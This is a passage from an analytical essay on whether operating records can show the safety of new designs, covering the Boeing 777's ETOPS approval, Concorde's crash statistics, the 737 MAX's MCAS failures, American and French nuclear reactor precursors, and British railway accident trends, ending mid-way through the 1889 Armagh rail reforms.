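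Even so, the tests could not have shown that the engines met the shutdown limit. The 3,670 flight hours amount to about 7,340 engine-hours, 3% of what the FAA normally wanted. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been 0.4 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 20 times the limit, even if no engine had failed in that time.

The FAA accepted the 777 because it had other evidence besides the tests. Under its "early ETOPS" method, the manufacturer goes through the problems that caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft, and shows what it has done to keep each one out of the new design. It must also include problems with its suppliers' equipment, and with similar equipment on other manufacturers' aircraft where the information is reasonably available. The manufacturer therefore uses the old record as a list of failures to design against, rather than as a failure rate.

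One item on such a list is moisture. The FAA says a major source of engine trouble on long flights had been water trapped in the small pipes that carry pressure readings to the engine controls. The water froze at altitude and disturbed the engine. A manufacturer using the early method must therefore repeatedly leave its test aircraft on the ground in humid and bad weather, then fly it for hours at cruising height. Boeing asked the FAA to require only high humidity, since humidity had caused the known problem. The FAA kept the wider wording because it wanted to find problems it did not yet know about.

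The rest of the method, as the FAA later wrote it into its rules, focuses on what is new. The manufacturer must separately test any technology it has no experience with. It runs an engine through 3,000 cycles of starting, reaching high power and shutting down, then takes it apart and inspects it. GE (2003) announced that a later 777 engine had completed 3,000 cycles and three 330-minute diversions while vibrating at more than twice the limit for production engines. Failures during flight testing must be of the kind and frequency that engineers would expect from aircraft already approved. The manufacturer keeps reporting and correcting problems during early service.

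European authorities had seen the same programme but were set to grant only 120 minutes. Norris reported that they had also said they would want 50,000 engine-hours in service before allowing 180 minutes for the 777 with GE engines. They wanted a chance to see serious early problems before aircraft flew three hours from an airport. They were not asking for proof that the engine met the shutdown limit either, since an engine that just met it would have about one shutdown in 50,000 hours.

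The American approval did not cover other engines on the same airframe, so the GE version had to fly its own 1,000 simulated airline flights. According to FlightGlobal, it was due for approval in December 1995 but only began that test the following March. Confidence later grew, and in 1998 a longer model, the 777-300, received its basic certificate and its 180-minute approval on the same day, which Boeing (1998) called a first for any manufacturer.

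Engine reliability improved over these years. The FAA had once thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve, but by 2007 it reported rates of 0.01 or lower. Long flights by twins grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance aimed at keeping fleets under the limits, but it was judging its own programme, and engines might have improved anyway. Its figures also combine many aircraft types, so they cannot be used to compare the 777's engines with those that had earned approval through service. Unlike the Comet, the 777 had no early losses. The first 777 that an airline lost was the one that landed short at Heathrow in 2008, more than 12 years after the type entered service.

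The Heathrow accident also shows a limit of the method. A review of past failures could not have revealed the ice problem, because nobody had yet recognised it. The problem brought down an aircraft only after thousands of hours of testing and twelve years of airline service.

### Concorde's single accident

Concorde's designers had much less relevant operating experience to rely on. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of other airliners. That speed led to a triangular wing, unusually steep landings, heat-resistant alloys and a higher cruising altitude. Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when a manufacturer abandons the familiar design. Fourteen aircraft were in service between 1976 and 2003, and one crashed outside Paris in July 2000. He counts about 50,000 flights and concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners.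 He says regulators should have refused to approve it.

The flight count looks too low. British Airways, which operated half the aircraft, says its own fleet made just under 50,000 flights. The aircraft that crashed belonged to Air France. French accident investigators also counted 57 burst or deflated tyres before the crash and put the average at one per 1,500 flights, which implies about 85,000 flights in all.

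Downer's comparison figure of 232 million Boeing 737 flights over the same period seems too high. It would have required nearly 4,000 aircraft, each flying six times a day, throughout those 27 years. Boeing did not deliver its 5,000th 737 until 2006, and the fleet was far smaller in the 1970s and 1980s.

One accident in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million. In 85,000 flights it is about 12 per million. To see how uncertain these rates are, suppose that accidents occur independently and that μ is the number expected over Concorde's whole career. The 95% interval runs from the value of μ at which even one accident would have been surprising to the value at which as few as one would have been:

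$$1-e^{-\mu}=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu\approx 0.025$$

$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu\approx 5.57$$

Dividing by 50,000 flights gives an interval from 0.5 to 111 fatal accidents per million flights. With 85,000 flights it is 0.3 to 66.

These intervals are too wide to support Downer's conclusion. Airbus's rates for the first two generations of jets, 2.45 and 1.11 fatal accidents per million flights, both fall within the interval for either flight count. An aircraft as safe as the first generation would have had a 19% chance of at least one fatal accident in 85,000 flights, and one as safe as the second a 9% chance. Concorde was probably more dangerous than its contemporaries, but a single crash is weak evidence of that, since the same calculation a day earlier would have ranked it the safest airliner in the world.

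The result is clear for the early Comets, which had three break-ups in fewer than 9,000 flights. The lower end of the interval for their accident rate is about 69 per million flights, well above the rate for any later generation of jets.

Concorde's tyre failures are better evidence about its safety than its crash rate. Its tyres failed more than 60 times as often as those on the Airbus A340, a conventional long-haul aircraft, for which the investigators put the rate at roughly one failure per 100,000 flights. Concorde took off very fast, and its wheels sat beneath wings full of fuel. Before 2000, debris from burst tyres had punctured its fuel tanks several times, including at Washington in 1979. On the day of the crash, a tyre ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. A piece of the tyre struck the wing, fuel poured out of a tank and caught fire, and 113 people died,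 four of them on the ground.

This supports Downer's view that an unusual design brings unusual dangers. It also suggests that Concorde's fleet, though small, was large enough to learn from, since it had produced 57 warnings in 24 years. The manufacturers and airlines made some changes after the Washington incident, but they did not line the tanks or fit a more resistant tyre until after the crash.

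### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX seemed to pose the opposite problem, since it was the latest version of one of the world's most familiar airliners. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was faulty.

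The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the airflow, the engines tended to lift its nose. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS helped the MAX handle like earlier 737s, and airlines could move their 737 pilots onto the new aircraft without simulator training. The similarity in handling therefore depended partly on a system that had no service record on the 737.

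American law lets a manufacturer add a new version of an aircraft to an existing certificate, which for the 737 dates from 1967. Under the changed-product rule, the new version must generally meet the safety requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. It can meet older requirements instead if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer requirement would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. If the changes are so extensive that regulators would have to examine almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

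The rule's questions are sensible, but someone has to notice which assumptions have changed. On earlier 737s, the motor that adjusts the tail could also run when it shouldn't, and pilots had a checklist for this that ended with switching the motor off. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as the same problem and deal with it within seconds. It therefore rated unwanted activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic, and let the system act on a single sensor.

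An MCAS failure differed from a runaway motor in several ways. A runaway motor keeps turning, but MCAS stopped when the pilot corrected it and started again five seconds later. On earlier models, a pilot could interrupt a runaway by pulling back on the control column, but Boeing had disabled that protection while MCAS was active. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crew had several apparent problems to deal with at once.

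Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. The first version worked only at high speed, required two signals to activate, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, and removed the requirement for one of the two signals. Some of the FAA officials responsible for evaluating the aircraft and its pilot training did not learn about the expansion until after the first crash.

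In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail moving by itself, but not the sensor failure that would cause it or all the alerts that would follow. A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not present MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended revising the changed-product rule so that regulators examine how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. In September 2020, the final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment of information and weak oversight by the FAA. It also described a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted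 MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

These findings explain the first crash better than the second. The Lion Air accident had a precursor the day before, when the same aircraft suffered the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested turning the motor off, and the flight landed safely. The crew's written report left out much of what had happened, including that they had turned the motor off, and the next crew took over without knowing this.

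Investigators soon suspected MCAS. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews how to recognise and stop the unwanted movement but did not name the software. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA still did not ground the aircraft, because it expected the directive to control the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first, before the new software was ready.

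The temporary remedy therefore relied on the assumption that had just failed, that a crew would quickly identify the problem and follow the old checklist. The Ethiopian pilots did turn the motor off, but the aircraft was flying very fast with the engines still at high thrust, and they could not move the tail by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The authorities in 2018 had a good idea of the cause but chose a remedy that left it in place, whereas the engineers who modified the Comet fleet after its first crash off Elba let it fly again without knowing the cause.

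Boeing eventually changed the software itself. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and can never move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

Downer attributes the crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings". He sees them, and the panel that blew out of another MAX in January 2024, as signs that Boeing's culture had changed. He also points out that regulators can demand special care for safety-critical parts, but that deciding which parts are critical is always a matter of interpretation. MCAS is a good example. It also shows a weakness in relying on design stability, because the 737's familiarity gave people a reason not to look closely at the new part.

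### When a claim of similarity is justified

Boeing relied on the records of earlier aircraft for both the 777 and the MAX, and the 777 differed more from its predecessors than the MAX did. The overall amount of change is therefore a poor guide to whether an old record applies. It matters more whether anyone has identified the specific way the two aircraft need to be alike, and has tested whether they are under conditions that could reveal a difference.

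For the 777, engineers had to show, for each known cause of engine failure, why it would not recur. They had to test new technology separately, and the GE version could not use the Pratt & Whitney version's approval. The case for the MAX relied on the claim that pilots would react to an MCAS failure as they had to a runaway motor on older 737s. Boeing could have tested this cheaply by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the faulty sensor and all its alerts. It would have had to repeat the test when it let MCAS move the stabilizer more than four times as far, since results from the weaker version would have been weak evidence of how crews would handle the stronger one.

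A claim that a new aircraft is similar to an old one also needs a test in service that can reveal errors before people die. Engine shutdowns provide that test for ETOPS, because they happen often enough to track and the FAA can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw approval when they increase. Concorde's burst tyres could have provided a similar test. On the MAX, the flight before the Lion Air crash gave a warning, but it did not reach anyone who could act on it in time.

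Even a well-supported claim covers only the failures that engineers know to look for. Boeing and the FAA could review every recorded cause of engine failure before the 777 entered service, but those causes did not yet include ice suddenly breaking loose inside the fuel system.

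## Nuclear reactors: few plants, many designs

On 24 September 1977, a false signal in a control system closed a water valve at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that had been running for half a year. Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Water circulates through its core under enough pressure to stay liquid and heats a separate supply of water, which boils and drives the turbine. When that separate supply ran short, the water in the reactor heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure.

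The valve received nine signals to open and close within 40 seconds and then stuck open, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. The NRC later noted that a relay that should have closed the valve was missing from the control circuit. NRC records show that the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch over about 21 minutes. The crew then realised that the valve was open and shut the block valve, another valve in the same pipe. The core was unharmed. It had been running at only 9.5% of full power, so there was little heat to remove.

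Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater. According to the NRC, it had the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse, Babcock & Wilcox, and the same rated output. Its relief valve also opened and failed to close. The shift supervisor at Davis-Besse later said the two events started almost exactly alike (Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*).

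Three Mile Island, however, was running at nearly full power, and closed valves blocked both of its backup water supplies, as the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported eight days after the accident. A light in the control room showed that the relief valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. Steam escaping through the valve made the tank beneath it look full of water. The operators had been trained never to let that tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to shut the block valve, and about half the core melted.

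The Davis-Besse crew had also cut back the emergency cooling, for the same reason. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, Bert Dunn, urged the company to warn its customers against this. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the company had sent no such warning by the time of the accident. Similarly, United Airlines' warning about the mountain in Virginia had not reached TWA's pilots.

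Even engineers who knew about the stuck valve might not have seen it as a step towards a meltdown. Before 1979, few of them would have believed that operators could fail to recognise the symptoms, according to the National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors*.

### What the industry and the regulator built

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It collects event reports from its members, works out which events matter to other plants, and tells those plants what to do about them. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, then check whether the plants have done it. The institute also rates each plant, and the utilities' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account. The companies competed little for customers, and another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants, so they had good reason to share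 their mistakes. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

In 1978, a review group recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979 to estimate how close each event had come to damaging a reactor core. The first major report followed in June 1982, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

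The analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure. They mark whatever broke during the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. In an invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. If the other generator has a 1-in-20 chance of failing, and the chance that nobody then restores power in time is 1 in 10, the chance of core damage is 1 in 200. Something similar happened at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in February 1996. A storm cut off outside power, and for almost two and a half hours a circuit breaker kept one generator from supplying its equipment. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

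Faulty equipment can also count as a precursor, even if nothing happens while it is out of service. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over the time it lasted, so a broken pump scores higher if it stays broken for three months than if it is fixed in a day. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million and calls an event "significant" at one in 1,000.

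The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scores one in 1,000, just enough to count as significant. In the NRC's original analysis, the event could have led to severe core damage only if the operators failed to close the block valve. The score therefore depended on how likely the analysts thought that mistake was, which is hard to estimate from equipment records. They did the analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island, where a crew had made the same mistake.

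### Fewer shutdowns and fewer precursors

American reactors had about 530 shutdowns in 1985, or roughly five per plant, according to the NRC. Events the agency classed as significant, which it counts separately, fell from almost 2.5 per plant that year to 0.1 in 2007. The NRC says the average reactor now activates its safety systems less than once a year, not counting tests.

*Learning by accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) looked at how long each American reactor ran before its next unplanned outage. Allowing for differences between plants, it found that the risk of an outage fell after Three Mile Island. This is good evidence that the industry became better at running its plants. But comparing the years before and after one accident cannot show how much of the change came from INPO, new NRC rules, or companies wanting to sell more electricity.

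The number of unplanned shutdowns is also weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown. In most unplanned shutdowns, the protection system works as designed and the plant cools down normally. Since 1988 the NRC has left these out of its count of accident precursors unless something else went wrong, because they add so little risk. Halving their number could leave the chance of a meltdown almost unchanged.

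A plant can also avoid shutdowns by running when it ought to stop. In late 2001 the NRC wanted plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. Davis-Besse's operator persuaded the agency to let it wait until a planned outage in February 2002. Inspectors then found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC scored the plant's condition at 6 in 1,000, its highest score for any event since 1991.

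The precursor scores come closer to measuring the risk of core damage. The table below adds up the scores of all significant precursors on the NRC's list. If the scores are right, each total is the number of core-damage accidents those events would have caused on average.

| Period | Significant precursors | Total of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 |
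| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–2023 | 1 | 0.006 |

The total for the first period is almost exactly one, and there was one such accident in those years, at Three Mile Island. The NRC leaves it off the list because the core really was damaged. The match is partly luck, because two events make up most of the total. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, adds 0.4, and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in 1978 adds 0.3.

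Those two events alone don't explain the fall between the 1970s and the 1980s. Without them, the 1970s total would still be about seven times the 1980s total, even though the country had more reactors in the 1980s. The NRC warns that its simplified calculations before 1992 may have overstated some risks, but it used them for both decades. It also thinks it missed some of the smaller precursors of the 1970s and 1980s, which would make the real improvement larger.

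The number of precursors has levelled off more recently. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, but finds no significant trend within the decade. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Emergency diesel generators have been getting worse and were involved in 16 precursors in three years, equal to the record set in 1990–1992.

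The scores cannot include a danger that the models leave out. Most of the NRC's plant models still do not cover fires or floods that start inside the plant, such as the fire at Browns Ferry, the worst event on the list. Analysts have to assess these dangers from other information.

### How often reactors melt down

By 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and ten accidents had melted at least part of a core, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*. That is one accident per 1,450 reactor-years, but the figure depends considerably on how an accident is defined. The last column below divides the 14,500 reactor-years by the number of accidents under each definition.

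| What counts as an accident | Number by 2011 | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Any core melt, with Fukushima as one accident | 10 | 1,450 |
| Any core melt, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 12 | 1,200 |
| A melted reactor at Chernobyl or Fukushima, where the releases were largest | 4 | 3,600 |
| The Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents | 2 | 7,250 |

The list of ten goes back to 1959 and includes two American experimental reactors. Another list, by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, has 67 nuclear accidents, many of which involved no melting. A narrow definition of an accident gives a figure closer to what the public fears but leaves almost no cases to count, and broadening it adds data about accidents that matter less.

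Engineers' calculations give much lower risks than past accidents suggest. The first large American study, in 1975, put the chance of core damage at one in 20,000 reactor-years. An NRC study of five plants in 1990 averaged about one in 11,000, and an industry report of 2008 gave one in 50,000. For a world fleet of 400 reactors, a rate based on past events implies a major accident every 25 years, while a calculated rate implies one every 2,500 years (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*).

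These figures describe different reactors. The calculations are for particular American plants at particular dates, while the historical average includes early experiments, so we would expect some gap if reactors have improved. But the calculated risks can also be too low. Downer notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that Fukushima's safety assessments underestimated the tsunami and assumed its backup generators would fail independently, when in fact the flood disabled them together. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette report that studies of actual accidents have "almost universally" found the calculated risks far too low, according to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE.

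Historical rates are easy to misuse as well. Soon after Fukushima, the engineer Bernard Laponche and the economist Benjamin Dessus argued in a French newspaper that a major accident in the European Union within 30 years was a certainty. They divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, which gives 1.22. As Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out, a probability cannot exceed one. The result is really the expected number of accidents. If accidents are independent and the rate never changes, the chance of at least one is

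$$1-e^{-1.22}\approx 0.70$$

For France alone, the same method gives an expected number of 0.49 and a 39% chance. Those figures would still be alarming, but they are based on the assumption that a French reactor in 2030 is as likely to explode as a Soviet reactor was in 1986.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested that assumption by fitting several models to the ten accidents, each with and without Fukushima.

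| Assumption about the accident rate | Estimate for 2010, per reactor-year | Estimate for 2011, after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| It has never changed | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| It has never changed, and the NRC's 1990 study is a good first guess | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| It changes by the same percentage every year | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| It drifts, so recent years are a better guide than distant ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

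In the third model, the rate fell by about 11% a year, halving every six years, and the fall was statistically significant. Most of the accidents did come early, when there were few reactors, but a model like this can make people badly overconfident. Its 2010 estimate implied one meltdown every 240 years across the 433 reactors then running, but another meltdown happened within months.

The fourth model reacts much more strongly to new events, because it gives ten-year-old evidence only about an eighth of the weight of new evidence. Fukushima raises its estimate 44-fold, although the paper's abstract puts the increase at a factor of ten. The new estimate, one in 510, implies 0.85 expected meltdowns worldwide in the following year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that a large increase is justified because Fukushima revealed weaknesses other countries might share, such as regulators too close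 to the companies they regulated and plants built where engineers had underestimated natural hazards. That is a fair point about what the accident taught, but neither it nor a single accident can establish whether the right multiple was three, ten or 44.

No power reactor melted down in the ten years after Fukushima. Four hundred reactors would have run for about 4,000 reactor-years in that time, and by the rule of three, the meltdown rate was probably below about one per 1,300 reactor-years. That limit is too loose to establish that the world's reactors are safer than the historical average, even after a decade without a meltdown.

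Because there have been few meltdowns, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette studied 175 nuclear incidents and accidents, measuring each by its cost. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), they found that the rate of events costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, to about 0.003 per reactor-year. The typical event also became cheaper after Three Mile Island. But the largest events became far more extreme, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. If that is right, the industry has learned more about preventing ordinary accidents than about preventing disasters, and a falling count of events would not show this difference.

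### Whether reactors are too varied to learn from

Downer thinks reactors lack the conditions that made airliners safe. There were only about 400 reactors in 2011. He argues that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only a tenth of the operating experience needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require.

The designs also vary more than those of airliners. Some reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, some heavy water and some gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Manufacturers adapt individual plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods, so two plants with the same design name can differ considerably. In Downer's view, this leaves regulators dependent on tests and calculations, with fewer and less useful lessons from each accident.

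Downer also objects to how experts dismiss accidents in other reactor designs. After Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, many of them said that the design involved had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer argues that anyone who excludes a design's accidents must also exclude its accident-free years, so removing Chernobyl from the record means removing all the years in which similar Soviet reactors ran safely. Only three of the ten core melts, at Three Mile Island, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima, involved the two types of water-cooled reactor that make up most of today's fleet, but counting only those three also means discarding the experience of every other type.

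This rule seems right for calculating accident rates, but it is too strict for learning from accidents, because part of an accident may be relevant to another design even when the rest is not. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, whereas most Western reactors lose power when that happens. But its operators had also switched off safety systems to finish a test, which the staff of any reactor could do. Similarly, accident-free years with one design are evidence about another only for the causes of accidents that both designs share.

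Downer accepts that some lessons carry over. He says, for example, that after Fukushima nobody is likely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground. He contrasts such lessons with the much more specific ones in aviation, such as those from the Aloha accident.

But the NRC's list suggests that a large part of the danger comes from features most plants share. At least 16 of the 57 significant precursors involved a loss of outside power, and these events occurred at several types of reactor. In the past decade, the equipment failures behind precursors most often involved emergency diesel generators. When inspectors found that a plant's own mistakes had added substantially to the risk, the usual reasons were inadequate procedures and a failure to correct known problems. Better maintenance of diesel generators, or better follow-up of faults, could help at plants with very different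 cores.

The list also allows a rough test of whether safety improved across designs. Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor. The other main American type is the boiling water reactor, which makes steam directly in the reactor vessel. Most of those in the United States came from a different manufacturer, General Electric. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, significant precursors fell from 28 to nine at pressurised water reactors and from 13 to three at boiling water reactors, which have had none since. The numbers are small, and new rules unconnected with the accident may have helped both types. Still, if lessons were as tied to particular designs as Downer suggests, we would expect boiling water reactors to have improved less.

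Operators did learn the specific lesson of Three Mile Island. In February 1980 a power failure knocked out many of the instruments at Crystal River in Florida, and a relief valve opened and stayed open. The operator kept the emergency cooling running because there was too little reliable information to justify stopping it. Crystal River was another Babcock & Wilcox plant, so the lesson had reached a similar reactor within a year, which had not happened after Davis-Besse.

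The equipment was slower to improve. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost its main feedwater again, an operator cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve again failed to close properly. This time the crew shut the block valve and restored the feedwater, but the NRC scored the event at one in 100, ten times its score for the 1977 event. Davis-Besse has had seven of the 57 significant precursors, more than any other plant. It had the same design, the same regulator and its own past failures to learn from, so a lack of relevant experience cannot explain its record.

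### France's standard reactors

France has done more than most countries to keep its reactors alike. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-controlled utility, runs all the country's power reactors. In 2021 there were 56, all pressurised water reactors, in three sizes: 32 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 and four of 1,450. If variety is what stops the nuclear industry from learning, the French fleet should do better.

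Standard designs have in some ways helped France learn from operating experience. In 1991 EDF found a leak from a cracked tube in the lid of a reactor at Bugey, near Lyon. It found similar cracks at other plants and decided to replace the lids across its fleet. American plants had tubes of the same alloy, but the regulator and the industry judged that the cracks posed no immediate danger, and most plants kept their lids. The same problem became serious at Davis-Besse in 2002. Besides its standard design, EDF had the advantage of owning both the reactor with the leak and all the others that might develop one.

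The same uniformity can spread a defect. In the autumn of 2021, an ultrasonic inspection at Civaux 1, one of the four largest reactors, revealed cracks near welds in the pipes that deliver emergency cooling water. Laboratory tests identified stress corrosion, which cracks metal under tension in certain chemical conditions. EDF had not expected it in those pipes. The company shut the other three reactors of the same size and soon found stress corrosion at Penly 1, one of the 1,300-megawatt reactors. By May 2022, 12 of France's 56 reactors were shut for crack-related checks or repairs. EDF's nuclear output in France fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest since 1988, partly because of these shutdowns and partly because of other maintenance.

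In July 2022, France's nuclear regulator at the time, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), attributed the pattern mainly to the layout of the pipes. In the four largest reactors and the 12 newer 1,300-megawatt reactors, hot and cooler water could settle in layers inside some of the pipes, and the temperature difference put extra stress on the welds. The 900-megawatt reactors have a different layout and were hardly affected. A crack in one reactor had therefore cast doubt on 16, but the other 40 were at much lower risk because the fleet was less uniform than its reputation suggested. If all 56 had shared the vulnerable layout, France might have had to choose between running reactors with suspect emergency pipes and losing most of its electricity.

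Inspectors found the cracks before any of the pipes broke, so the episode was a safety success as well as an expensive design failure. It also suggests a drawback of design stability that Downer's account of aviation barely covers. When machines are more alike, a failure in one is a more useful warning about the others, but more of them may have to stop because of it.

ASN's explanation soon proved incomplete. In early 2023 EDF reported another crack at Penly 1, in a pipe where it had thought the layout made stress corrosion unlikely. The crack ran about a quarter of the way round the pipe and was up to 23 millimetres deep, in a wall 27 millimetres thick. Workers had repaired the weld there twice during construction, which ASN said could have changed the stresses in the metal. Inspectors would not have picked out that weld from the standard design or from experience at other reactors. ASN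 told EDF to revise its inspection programme, and EDF began searching its construction records for other repaired welds.

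## Railways: accident inquiries and slowly changing equipment

Parliament allowed Britain's Board of Trade to appoint railway inspectors in 1840, ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. The inspectors investigated accidents and published their findings, but for half a century they could not make an existing railway change its equipment. Their present-day successor, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), started work in October 2005 and had sent investigators out 752 times by the end of 2024, according to the Department for Transport.

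Railways are a useful test of Downer's argument about stable designs because their equipment lasts a long time. Trains commonly run for 30 or 40 years, and some Victorian signal boxes were still working in this century. If stability makes a safety record useful, railways should have learned well from theirs.

### How often trains crash

Evans (2020), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, counted 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019, in which 321 people died. He assumed that accidents happen at random around an average that changes by a constant percentage each year:

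$$\lambda_t = \alpha\, k_t\, e^{\beta t}$$

Here λ is the expected number of accidents in period *t*, *k* is the distance all trains travelled, α sets the general level and β is the yearly trend. In the best fit, accidents per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and so halved about every nine years. There were 25 fatal accidents in 1967–1971 and one in 2002–2006.

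For 2019 the fitted curve gives 0.17 fatal accidents a year. Accidents have not become less deadly over the period, so Evans multiplies by the long-run average of 3.96 deaths per accident and gets 0.69 deaths a year. He had to rely on the curve because no such accident had happened since 2007. The rail industry's risk model, which uses data on precursors as well as accidents, has consistently given higher figures. For 2016 its figure was 2.3 deaths a year, compared with Evans's 0.9.

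A fatal accident at Carmont in Scotland ended the quiet period in 2020. A second followed at Talerddig in Wales in 2024, according to the *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body. If Evans's trend had continued, we would have expected about 0.7 fatal accidents in the five years from 2020 to 2024. The chance of two or more would have been about 16%, so two accidents don't show that the trend has stopped.

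The British decline in accidents per train-kilometre is close to the 7% annual decline in deaths per boarding that Barnett and Reig Torra found for air travel, though the different measures make the comparison rough. Railways replaced their equipment more slowly than airlines did, but their safety did not improve clearly faster.

Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles fell by only 3.8% a year, and those at level crossings rose from 16 in 1977–1981 to 30 in 1982–1986. Evans suggests that replacing staffed crossings with certain automatic ones may have caused the rise. If so, new equipment temporarily undid some of the earlier progress.

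Evans has made similar estimates for Europe. According to ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), he found that collisions, derailments and the resulting deaths fell by around 6% a year between 1990 and 2019. But Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, attributes only about 3% of railway deaths to train accidents, or 1% if suicides are included. Broader counts can therefore move differently. EU railways had more "significant" accidents in 2021 and again in 2022, when Eurostat recorded 1,566.

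A single disaster can also interrupt the improvement. In February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided at Tempi in Greece, killing 57 people, according to The Independent. A stationmaster had sent the passenger train onto the wrong track, and work to restore the line's remote signalling was years late.

### Armagh and the law of 1889

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday school children and their families stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom. The crew decided to take the front carriages to the next station and come back for the others. The train's vacuum brake worked only on carriages connected to the engine, so once the crew had uncoupled the rear ten, only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held them. The front part rolled back slightly as it started and nudged the rear carriages, which ran down the hill into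 the next train. About 80 people died.

The next train was there because the company spaced its trains by time. Staff let it leave a set number of minutes after the excursion train, without knowing whether the line ahead was clear.

Within twelve weeks Parliament passed an act that let the Board of Trade order three changes on passenger railways:

- Block signalling divides a line into sections. A signaller lets a train into a section only after learning that the previous train has left it.
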